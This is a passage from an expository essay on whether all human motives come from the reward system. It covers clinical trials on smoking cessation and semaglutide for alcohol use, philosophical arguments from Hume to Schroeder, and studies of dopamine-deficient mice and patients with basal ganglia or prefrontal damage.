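If inborn responses to reward cause such failures, people with a stronger tendency to approach rewards should find it harder to quit. *The Role of Pavlovian Bias in Smoking Cessation Success* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 86 young smokers at a clinic in Seoul. The smokers received counselling and either medication or nicotine replacement for about five weeks. They played the game in which people must learn when to press a button and when to hold back, both before and after treatment.

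Before treatment, the smokers showed the usual bias, choosing correctly 80 per cent of the time when they had to press to win and 66 per cent when they had to hold back to win. Lee and colleagues estimated how much the prospect of winning pushed each person towards pressing, and used these estimates to predict who would quit.

The abstract links a stronger bias to failure, but the bias alone did not predict who quit. It mattered only in combination with attendance, which the researchers used as a sign of motivation. People who came to the clinic more often were more likely to quit, but this link was weaker in those with a strong bias. The size of the model's coefficients suggests that it counts both measures in standard deviations. If so, attendance one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds of quitting by about 3.1 for a smoker with an average bias, but by only 1.3 for one whose bias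 was one standard deviation above average.

This fits the idea that an urge matters most when it conflicts with a plan. A smoker who doesn't want to quit has no plan for the bias to interfere with. But the evidence for the combined effect was modest (p = 0.03), and attendance is a poor measure of motivation, since people may stop coming because they have started smoking again. The game also used abstract patterns, money and shocks, so it didn't measure how strongly cigarettes attracted the participants.

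After treatment, the bias towards reward had increased in the people who quit smoking but not in those who didn't. Lee and colleagues suggest that going without nicotine lowers dopamine and so strengthens the bias, which could make relapse more likely. But if the game measures the relevant urge, the people who quit were resisting a stronger urge than before.

### Less alcohol without trying

Semaglutide, which helps people lose weight by reducing hunger, may also reduce the desire for alcohol. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025) gave 48 people low doses of semaglutide or a placebo for nine weeks. None of them was seeking treatment or trying to drink less, so the drug can't have worked by helping them carry out a plan to cut down.

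Those who took semaglutide reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. But they drank on just as many days, and their average over all days didn't fall reliably. In a laboratory, the researchers also offered people their favourite drink and paid them to delay starting for up to 50 minutes. Semaglutide made no difference to how long they waited or whether they drank at all. Among the 25 people with complete results, those on semaglutide drank less once they started. They may have felt full or satisfied sooner, which would be a different effect from finding the first drink easier to refuse.

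Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, tested a higher dose for 26 weeks in 108 people with obesity who did want treatment. Everyone was also offered therapy. At the start, both groups drank heavily on about 17 days in 30. By the end, this had fallen to about 5 days with semaglutide and 9 with the placebo. Craving also fell further with semaglutide, as did a blood marker of alcohol, which participants couldn't misreport.

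The placebo group's improvement shows that people can cut down a great deal without the drug, though some of it may reflect who joins a trial and when. The researchers gave participants blindfolds and headphones during the injections, but participants may still have guessed their treatment, because 57 per cent of those on semaglutide felt nauseous, compared with 7 per cent on the placebo.

Results for semaglutide pills are less clear. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reports fewer heavy drinking days in its trial. But *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (Hedrih, 2026) notes that the trial missed its main target and that participants didn't drink less often.

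It isn't certain where in the body semaglutide acts to reduce drinking. Animal experiments suggest that drugs of this type have to act on the brain to do so. In an earlier trial by Klausen's team, a related drug, exenatide, weakened the response of reward-related brain areas to pictures of alcohol, but it didn't reduce heavy drinking overall. In the 2026 trial, people on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut down more on heavy drinking. They may have lost weight partly because they drank fewer calories, or the drug may have reduced their appetite for both food and alcohol.

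These trials suggest that some of the trouble in addiction comes from the strength of the urge, since people drank less when a drug seemed to weaken it, even if they hadn't planned to. They don't show that planning was working normally, because a weaker urge would also help someone whose planning was poor. AJMC (2026), a medical news outlet, notes that Klausen and colleagues collected no data on drinking after the trial, so nobody knows whether the urge to drink returns when people stop the injections, as the urge to eat seems to.

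## Does the planner have a motive that does not come from reward?

A dieter who walks past the bakery only because she thinks she ought to keep her promise to her brother may have a motive from outside the reward system. People who drank less on semaglutide or gave up cocaine for vouchers needn't have had such a motive.

Philosophers have argued for nearly three centuries about whether a thought like hers can by itself motivate anyone to act. More recently, neuroscientists have studied animals and people who seem to know what would be good for them but don't act on it.

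### Can a reason move someone by itself?

David Hume argued in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone can't motivate action. He thought reasoning could discover only how ideas are related, as in arithmetic, and what causes what. A dieter can work out that going into a bakery would break a promise she made, but this won't affect what she does unless she cares about keeping it. Hume thought that when people believe reason has defeated a passion, a calm passion has usually defeated a violent one. Calm passions produce so little feeling that people mistake them for reason.

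The philosopher Michael Smith gave the claim a more exact form in 1987. In simplified terms,

motivating reason to do something = desire for an outcome + belief that doing it would help to bring that outcome about

Smith argued that desires differ from beliefs in how they respond to the facts. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge should give up the belief when she sees that there isn't any, but if she wants milk, she can go on wanting it and will be disposed to buy some. Anyone with a goal is also disposed to change the world to fit it, so on Smith's account anyone with a goal has a desire. The dieter would then desire to keep her promise even if she felt no longing to.

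This makes desire a very broad category, perhaps too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) describes a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and is so nervous that he serves that way. He is disposed to do what he thinks will cause a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, cites Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. He gets no pleasure from this and can't give a reason for it, so it seems wrong to say he wants the radios on.

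Thomas Nagel accepted in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that people want to do whatever they do intentionally, but he denied that this desire always explains the action. Hunger just comes over a person, but someone who realises that she will need Italian in Rome next month may want to study it because she has recognised a reason to. A follower of Hume can reply that she already cared about her own future. Nagel thought the reason came first, since she would have a reason to prepare for Rome even if she did not care about it now.

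Christine Korsgaard added in 1986 that Hume's own account depends on people responding to reasons. A patient may want to be well, know that she needs an injection, and still be too frightened to have it. Her desire and belief don't automatically produce the action, so she also has to be moved by the connection between them. Korsgaard argued that people can fail to respond to moral reasons in the same way, and that these failures don't prove that moral reasons can't move anyone.

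Smith himself wanted to keep part of this view. In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989), he set out three claims that seem true individually but hard to reconcile. They are that a moral judgement expresses a belief, that anyone who makes one has some motivation to act on it, and that motivation requires a desire. But beliefs and desires are different states, so it is unclear how a belief could guarantee a desire.

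Smith argues that judging something good motivates a person only if they are rational. Michael Stocker had pointed out that tired, ill or despairing people may see all the good they could do and have no will to do it. Smith treats this as a failure of rationality, much like failing to draw an obvious conclusion.

Philippa Foot's comparison with etiquette challenges all these replies. A guest who knows that etiquette requires a third-person reply to a formal invitation may not care, and no one would call her irrational. The dieter could likewise know the rule about promises without caring about it, so we would still have to explain why she adopts it as her own.

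### Is wanting a kind of belief?

If believing that something is good were enough to make a person want it, the simplest explanation would be that wanting is a kind of belief. *Desire Beyond Belief* describes how David Lewis expressed this idea in decision theory, which represents beliefs as probabilities and desires as values. Write A for "I keep my promise" and G for "keeping it is good", and suppose for simplicity that things are either good or not. The proposal is

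V(A) = P(G)

where V(A) is how much the dieter wants to keep her promise and P(G) is how probable she thinks it is that keeping it is good.

In the decision theory that Lewis used, V(A) is the value the dieter expects if A is true, so learning that A is true doesn't change it. But under the proposal, V(A) equals P(G) before she learns this and P(G given A) afterwards. The two probabilities must therefore be equal, whatever she believes.

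Suppose she thinks that A and G each have a 50 per cent chance of being true and that neither affects the other. The four combinations then have a probability of 1/4 each, and P(G) and P(G given A) are both 1/2. A friend she trusts then tells her that at least one of A and G is true. This rules out the combination in which both are false and leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. P(G) is now 2/3, but P(G given A) is still 1/2, so the proposal requires her to want the same thing to two different degrees.

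*Absolute value as belief* (2010) discusses Ruth Weintraub's objection that no sensible opponent of Hume would accept the equation. Nagel, for example, doesn't need it, because he can hold that recognising a reason usually produces some desire without claiming that the desire always matches a probability. Lewis's result rules out a simple theory of how belief could move people, but belief might still move them.

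### Wanting not to want

A smoker's wish that she didn't crave cigarettes can itself be a desire. Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people can have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. In one encyclopedia's example, a woman kept awake by a drunken reveller wants to yell at him, but she also wants not to act on that desire. She may only be afraid that he will throw rocks at her window, in which case her second-order desire serves an ordinary one.

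Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, explains valuing something as having a second-order desire, a desire to desire it. An addict may want the drug intensely and hate wanting it, so he desires the drug without valuing it. People can also be mistaken about what is valuable, because Lewis defines values as what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions.

The dieter can therefore reject her urge for the bun and still be acting on a desire. But it isn't obvious why a second-order desire should count for more than a first-order one. Gary Watson pointed out in 1975 that a second-order desire is just another desire, which a person could also reject. Someone with anorexia may want not to want food, and that wish may be part of her illness.

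In *Values, Agency, and Welfare*, Raibley (2013) describes a theory on which valuing also involves a person's emotions and her sense of who she is. This helps explain why giving in to a craving can feel like a defeat, but it leaves open whether the dieter's sense of who she is comes even partly from reward.

### Desire as part of the reward system

Timothy Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, distinguishes three kinds of theory, which define desires by the actions they lead to, by the pleasure and sorrow they bring, or by their role in learning from reward. He defends a theory of the last kind. He and Nomy Arpaly say that to desire something for its own sake is to constitute it as a reward, which in practice means that the dopamine system uses it as a signal to learn from.

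According to the theory, people can desire more than selfish or bodily pleasures for their own sake. Schroeder's examples include tasting peaches, a hockey team winning a trophy, and not telling lies. So the dieter could want to keep her word for its own sake, and her motive would still depend on her reward system.

In a chapter of *The Nature of Desire* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017), Schroeder bases part of his case on how the brain produces movement. Seeing a friend may prepare someone both to hug him and to shake his hand. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that includes the striatum, normally hold back all such movements, but release one when they receive the right combination of perceptions, thoughts and dopamine. For example, a woman who finds a new book on her desk prepares to reach for it, and if new books are rewarding to her, a dopamine signal helps release the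 movement.

Schroeder considers two ways a thought might produce an action without the reward system's help. It might overpower the basal ganglia, but this is probably what happens in the tics of Tourette syndrome, which people often experience as alien to them. Or past rewards might have trained the basal ganglia so strongly that the thought sets off the action regardless of the dopamine signal, but that would be a habit. Keeping a promise for a good reason doesn't seem to be a tic or a habit, so Schroeder concludes that it needs the reward system.

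Schroeder's argument concerns how thought leads to action, but it doesn't explain how keeping promises became rewarding for the dieter. If she made it rewarding by reasoning, much as an arbitrary image became rewarding in McDougle's experiment once it counted as success, Nagel could accept almost everything Schroeder says about the brain.

The theory also has the odd consequence that a creature that could never move or feel could still have desires, as long as it learned in the right way. The encyclopedia article acknowledges this.

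Pober thinks Schroeder identifies desire with the wrong part of the reward system. In his example, Marge has never eaten frog legs and finds the idea disgusting, but she tries them to please her host and loves them. If desire depends on what the brain treats as a reward when it arrives, Marge seems to have desired frog legs before she tasted them. Pober instead identifies desire with the reward the system expects, so Marge acquires the desire by learning what to expect.

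Arpaly and Schroeder think that an addict's reward system predicts more reward than the drug brings. They think the addict is less responsible for what he does because this error isn't a desire. If Pober is right that the prediction is the desire, this reason for holding him less responsible no longer applies.

### Noble and base motives

If keeping a promise and eating a bun both depend on the reward system, we need to explain why one motive seems noble and the other base. Steven Byrnes, who writes about how the brain produces motivation, argues that the neocortex comes up with both noble and base plans, and that circuits in the brainstem evaluate them all. He rejects the popular idea that noble motives come from the neocortex and base ones from older parts of the brain. He thinks noble motives often come from social instincts, such as the desire for respect from people we admire, and that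 these instincts are as much a part of our biology as hunger.

The brainstem evaluates thoughts about the future, so the same plan can get a different score when a person thinks about it differently. Suppose a woman's thought of going to the gym scores −3 and her thought of being healthy scores 4. "I'll go to the gym and be healthy" scores 1, so she goes. If tiredness subtracts 2, the plan scores −1 and she stays on the sofa. But being healthy still appeals to her, so she keeps looking for a way to make the plan attractive. She may feel that her reason is fighting her body, although the brainstem produces both the appeal of health and the reluctance to move.

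Byrnes also explains why the struggle usually seems to be on behalf of noble aims. Someone who is late for an appointment and wonders how she could still stop for sweets soon thinks about being late and breaking her diet. These thoughts are unpleasant, so she stops planning. Planning something honourable brings more pleasant thoughts, so she can keep going for longer. This explanation may underestimate how hard people work on their excuses. A dieter who decides that a friend's fortieth birthday doesn't count can think about eating cake without the unpleasant thought of breaking her diet.

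The psychiatrist Scott Alexander objects that stimulants make noble choices easier, while alcohol, tiredness and stress make them harder. When he is drunk, forgetting the benefits of behaving well doesn't seem to be the problem. He thinks this suggests that the two kinds of motive come from different places, and that drugs can strengthen one relative to the other. He also finds that resisting an itch while meditating takes effort long after he has run out of new ways to think about it.

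Byrnes replies that the brainstem counts concentration and physical effort against a plan, more heavily when a person is tired and less heavily when they have taken stimulants. Noble plans such as homework and exercise tend to take effort, and so does finding a more attractive way to think about them. An itch is hard to resist because the brainstem keeps forcing attention back to it.

Some experiments support this reply. In 2011, Margaret Wardle and colleagues found that amphetamine made healthy people more willing to do a harder task for more money. In 2020, Andrew Westbrook and colleagues found that the stimulant methylphenidate could make people more willing to do mental work for money. Earning money in an experiment isn't an especially noble goal, so stimulants seem to favour effort more generally.

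But the drugs may also change base urges directly. Amphetamine reduces appetite, and alcohol activates the AgRP neurons that make mice hungry. A better test would compare a noble act that takes no effort with a base act that takes a lot of effort. If alcohol made people less willing to press a button to give to charity, but no less willing to walk a mile for chips, that would be evidence for Alexander's view.

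### Knowing what to do and not doing it

In 1995 Qun-Yong Zhou and Richard Palmiter reported breeding mice that couldn't make dopamine. A few weeks after birth, the mice became inactive and, like the rats that had lost their dopamine cells, stopped eating even with food beside them. Levodopa restored both their dopamine and their eating for several hours at a time.

The mice might have starved because they could hardly move or because they hadn't learned where to find food. Siobhan Robinson and colleagues tested these explanations in 2005 by putting such mice in a T-shaped maze with food on one side. Caffeine made the mice active enough to run the maze, but they didn't favour the side with the food. When the researchers later gave them levodopa, the mice behaved as if they had already learned where the food was.

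Mice can learn where food is without dopamine, but they seem to need dopamine to go and get it. This fits Schroeder's theory well, though the evidence is about how mice, which can't make promises, search for food.

Parkinson's disease provides similar evidence about people. It kills dopamine cells in the midbrain, and patients find it hard to start an action or switch to a new one. Schroeder points out that their judgements about what they have reason to do stay the same. He argues that if a judgement could move people without the reward system, these patients should be able to act on theirs.

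Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, makes it hard to start almost any action, good or bad. But an action may need dopamine without getting its motive from reward, just as a person needs vocal cords to voice an opinion but doesn't get the opinion from them.

Dominique Laplane and colleagues described patients who could sit for hours doing nothing after damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain, although they did fairly well on intelligence tests. One man stood with his hands on a lawnmower for 45 minutes, unable to start mowing, until his son told him to move.

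In 2008 Liane Schmidt and colleagues asked 13 patients of this kind to squeeze a handle. They could squeeze harder when told to. But when a harder squeeze earned more money, they didn't adjust their effort to the amount at stake, even though changes in their sweating showed that they reacted to it. The damage seems to have broken the connection between valuing the money and working for it. Thirteen unmedicated patients with Parkinson's disease did squeeze harder for more money, so a partial loss of dopamine doesn't always break that connection.

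An instruction moved these patients when money didn't, which may lend some support to Nagel and Korsgaard. Perhaps a person can act because she thinks someone has asked her to, without any incentive. But the man with the lawnmower presumably knew that he meant to mow the lawn, and this didn't get him started. His son's voice may have worked more like a cue than a reason. Researchers could test whether a promise that a patient made the day before moves her more effectively than money does.

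Some patients who do nothing may also have no plans to carry out. Schroeder describes people with temporary damage just in front of the motor cortex who said, after they recovered, that they had had no spontaneous impulse to act or even to think. One woman said she hadn't spoken because "I had nothing to say." If a patient never thinks of anything to do, her inactivity doesn't show that a judgement is powerless without reward.

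### Good advice and bad choices

People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which helps to represent value, can still act but may choose badly. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a man, EVR, who had lost this area in tumour surgery. He was still highly intelligent, but he lost his savings in a bad business deal and could spend hours deciding where to eat. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later found that he could describe the options in social situations, predict their consequences and reason about moral dilemmas as well as other people could.

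Antoine Bechara and colleagues devised a card game in 1994 to study this kind of problem. Two of the four decks pay $100 per card but bring losses of $1,250 every ten cards, for a net loss of $250. The other two pay $50 per card and bring losses of $250 every ten cards, for a net gain of $250. Healthy people gradually move to the decks with the smaller payments, but patients like EVR often don't. In 1997 the same researchers reported that three of six patients could explain which decks were bad but kept choosing them.

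Damasio proposed that healthy people rely on emotional reactions to warn them away from bad options, and that these patients have lost these reactions. If so, knowing what is good for oneself isn't enough to make someone choose it, which fits Hume's view. But the bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, and patients with damage in this area did as well as healthy people. They may have done badly in the original game because they were slow to change a learned value.

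Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that some patients with this damage make sincere moral judgements without being motivated by them, which would refute the second of Smith's three claims. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that judging an imaginary case on paper differs from judging what one ought to do right now, and that these patients may have trouble only with the second kind of judgement. Smith could also reply that the damage makes the patients irrational, which would protect his claim. But this reply would be less convincing if the missing motivation were his only evidence of their irrationality.

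### What would show that a motive doesn't come from reward?

To test whether all motives come from reward, we need a way to identify rewards without looking at what people choose. If we call anything a person does rewarding just because she did it, no experiment could refute the claim. The answer also depends on what "come from" means.

| Claim | What would refute it |
| --- | --- |
| People act only to feel better or avoid feeling worse | Someone knowingly gives up her own best feelings for another goal |
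| Every motive grows out of innate rewards | A goal moves someone although it has no link, past or present, to any innate reward |
| Every deliberate action needs the reward system | Someone carries out new plans although her reward system responds to none of their outcomes |

People's willingness to suffer for strangers is evidence against the first claim. In 1981 Daniel Batson and colleagues had 44 students watch a woman, Elaine, who seemed to be getting electric shocks, and offered them the chance to take her place. Some students would have to keep watching if they refused, while others could leave. Among those who could leave, 91 per cent of the students who thought Elaine was like them agreed to take her place, compared with 18 per cent of those who thought she wasn't. Batson expected students to feel more for someone like themselves. If the students who thought Elaine was like them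 had only wanted to stop feeling upset, most of those who could leave should have done so.

They may have expected to feel guilty afterwards, though, and leaving wouldn't have prevented that. There were also only 11 students in each group.

People who die for others can't expect to enjoy anything afterwards, unless they believe in an afterlife. In 2006 Ross McGinnis, an American soldier in Baghdad, covered a grenade with his body and saved four others in his vehicle, although he could have jumped clear. A defender of the first claim might say that he acted to avoid the guilt of escaping. Suppose he could have escaped and taken a pill that made him forget his friends and feel content. If he would still have chosen to save them, his own feelings weren't what he cared about most. We can't know what he would have chosen, and he had only seconds to act, unlike the hunger strikers of 1981, who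 had weeks to reconsider.

The first claim is therefore hard to believe, but these deaths don't refute the other two. On Byrnes's view, a plan has to be attractive only when a person thinks of it, so the thought of his friends surviving could have moved McGinnis even though he wouldn't be there to see it. Raibley discusses a related worry, that if people benefit whenever they achieve what they value, nobody can sacrifice themselves. We can avoid this mistake by separating whose desire it is from what the desire is for. McGinnis's own desire was for other people to live.

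Concern for others may be partly innate. In 2014 Abigail Marsh and colleagues compared 19 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger with 20 who hadn't. On average, the donors had a larger right amygdala, and it responded more to frightened faces. In 2007 William Harbaugh and colleagues found that activity in the ventral striatum rose when money went from participants to a food bank, even when they had no choice. These studies suggest that other people's suffering and relief can affect the reward system directly, but they don't show that this effect is why people help.

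The second claim is the hardest to test, because every adult has received years of praise and blame. Even if the dieter expects no approval for keeping her promise, she may care about promises because her parents approved when she kept them as a child.

The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1937 that a motive can become independent of whatever first produced it, as when a former sailor still longs for the sea. We can roughly test this with the learning rule for stored values. With a learning rate of 0.2, the stored value of an action that no longer brings any reward falls to about 1 per cent of its original level after 20 repetitions. If the dieter keeps hundreds of promises that bring her no reward, an old stored value can't explain why. But she may feel proud each time she keeps one, and that pride would be a reward.

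The third claim has the most support, which comes from the mice without dopamine and the patients with damaged basal ganglia. It could still be false. A patient who wouldn't work for food, money or company but reliably went out of her way to keep new promises would be strong evidence against it.

### Defeating evolution's purpose

With contraception, a couple use planning to get sexual pleasure, one of the strongest innate rewards, without its usual result. The pleasure evolved because it led our ancestors to have children, so the couple may seem to have overridden the reward. But they have defeated only its evolutionary function, and their reward system still gets what it responds to.

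This is possible because the pleasure doesn't depend on whether anyone conceives. *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure carries information about what is good for survival and reproduction without representing it as such. That information can also be out of date. *The economics of innate rewards* (Letrouit, 2023) gives the example of energy bars, which contain so much sugar that they can be intensely rewarding but unhealthy to eat regularly.

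Some dangers trigger no innate reaction. Asbestos and radioactivity don't smell bad or hurt at first, so people avoid them only because they know both are harmful. This takes planning, but someone who avoids asbestos for fear of a painful illness is still acting on an innate dislike of pain.

A couple who have IVF do the opposite of a couple who use contraception, by pursuing reproduction without the sexual pleasure that evolved to promote it. They go through injections and an operation to have a child, though they may be looking forward to other innate rewards, such as holding their baby.

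A celibate priest gives up both the pleasure of sex and the chance to have children. If he still feels the urge to have sex, he is acting against it, just as the dieter acts against her urge to eat when she keeps her promise. He might keep his vow from a motive that does not come from reward, or he might keep it for other rewards, such as the company of other believers and the hope of heaven.
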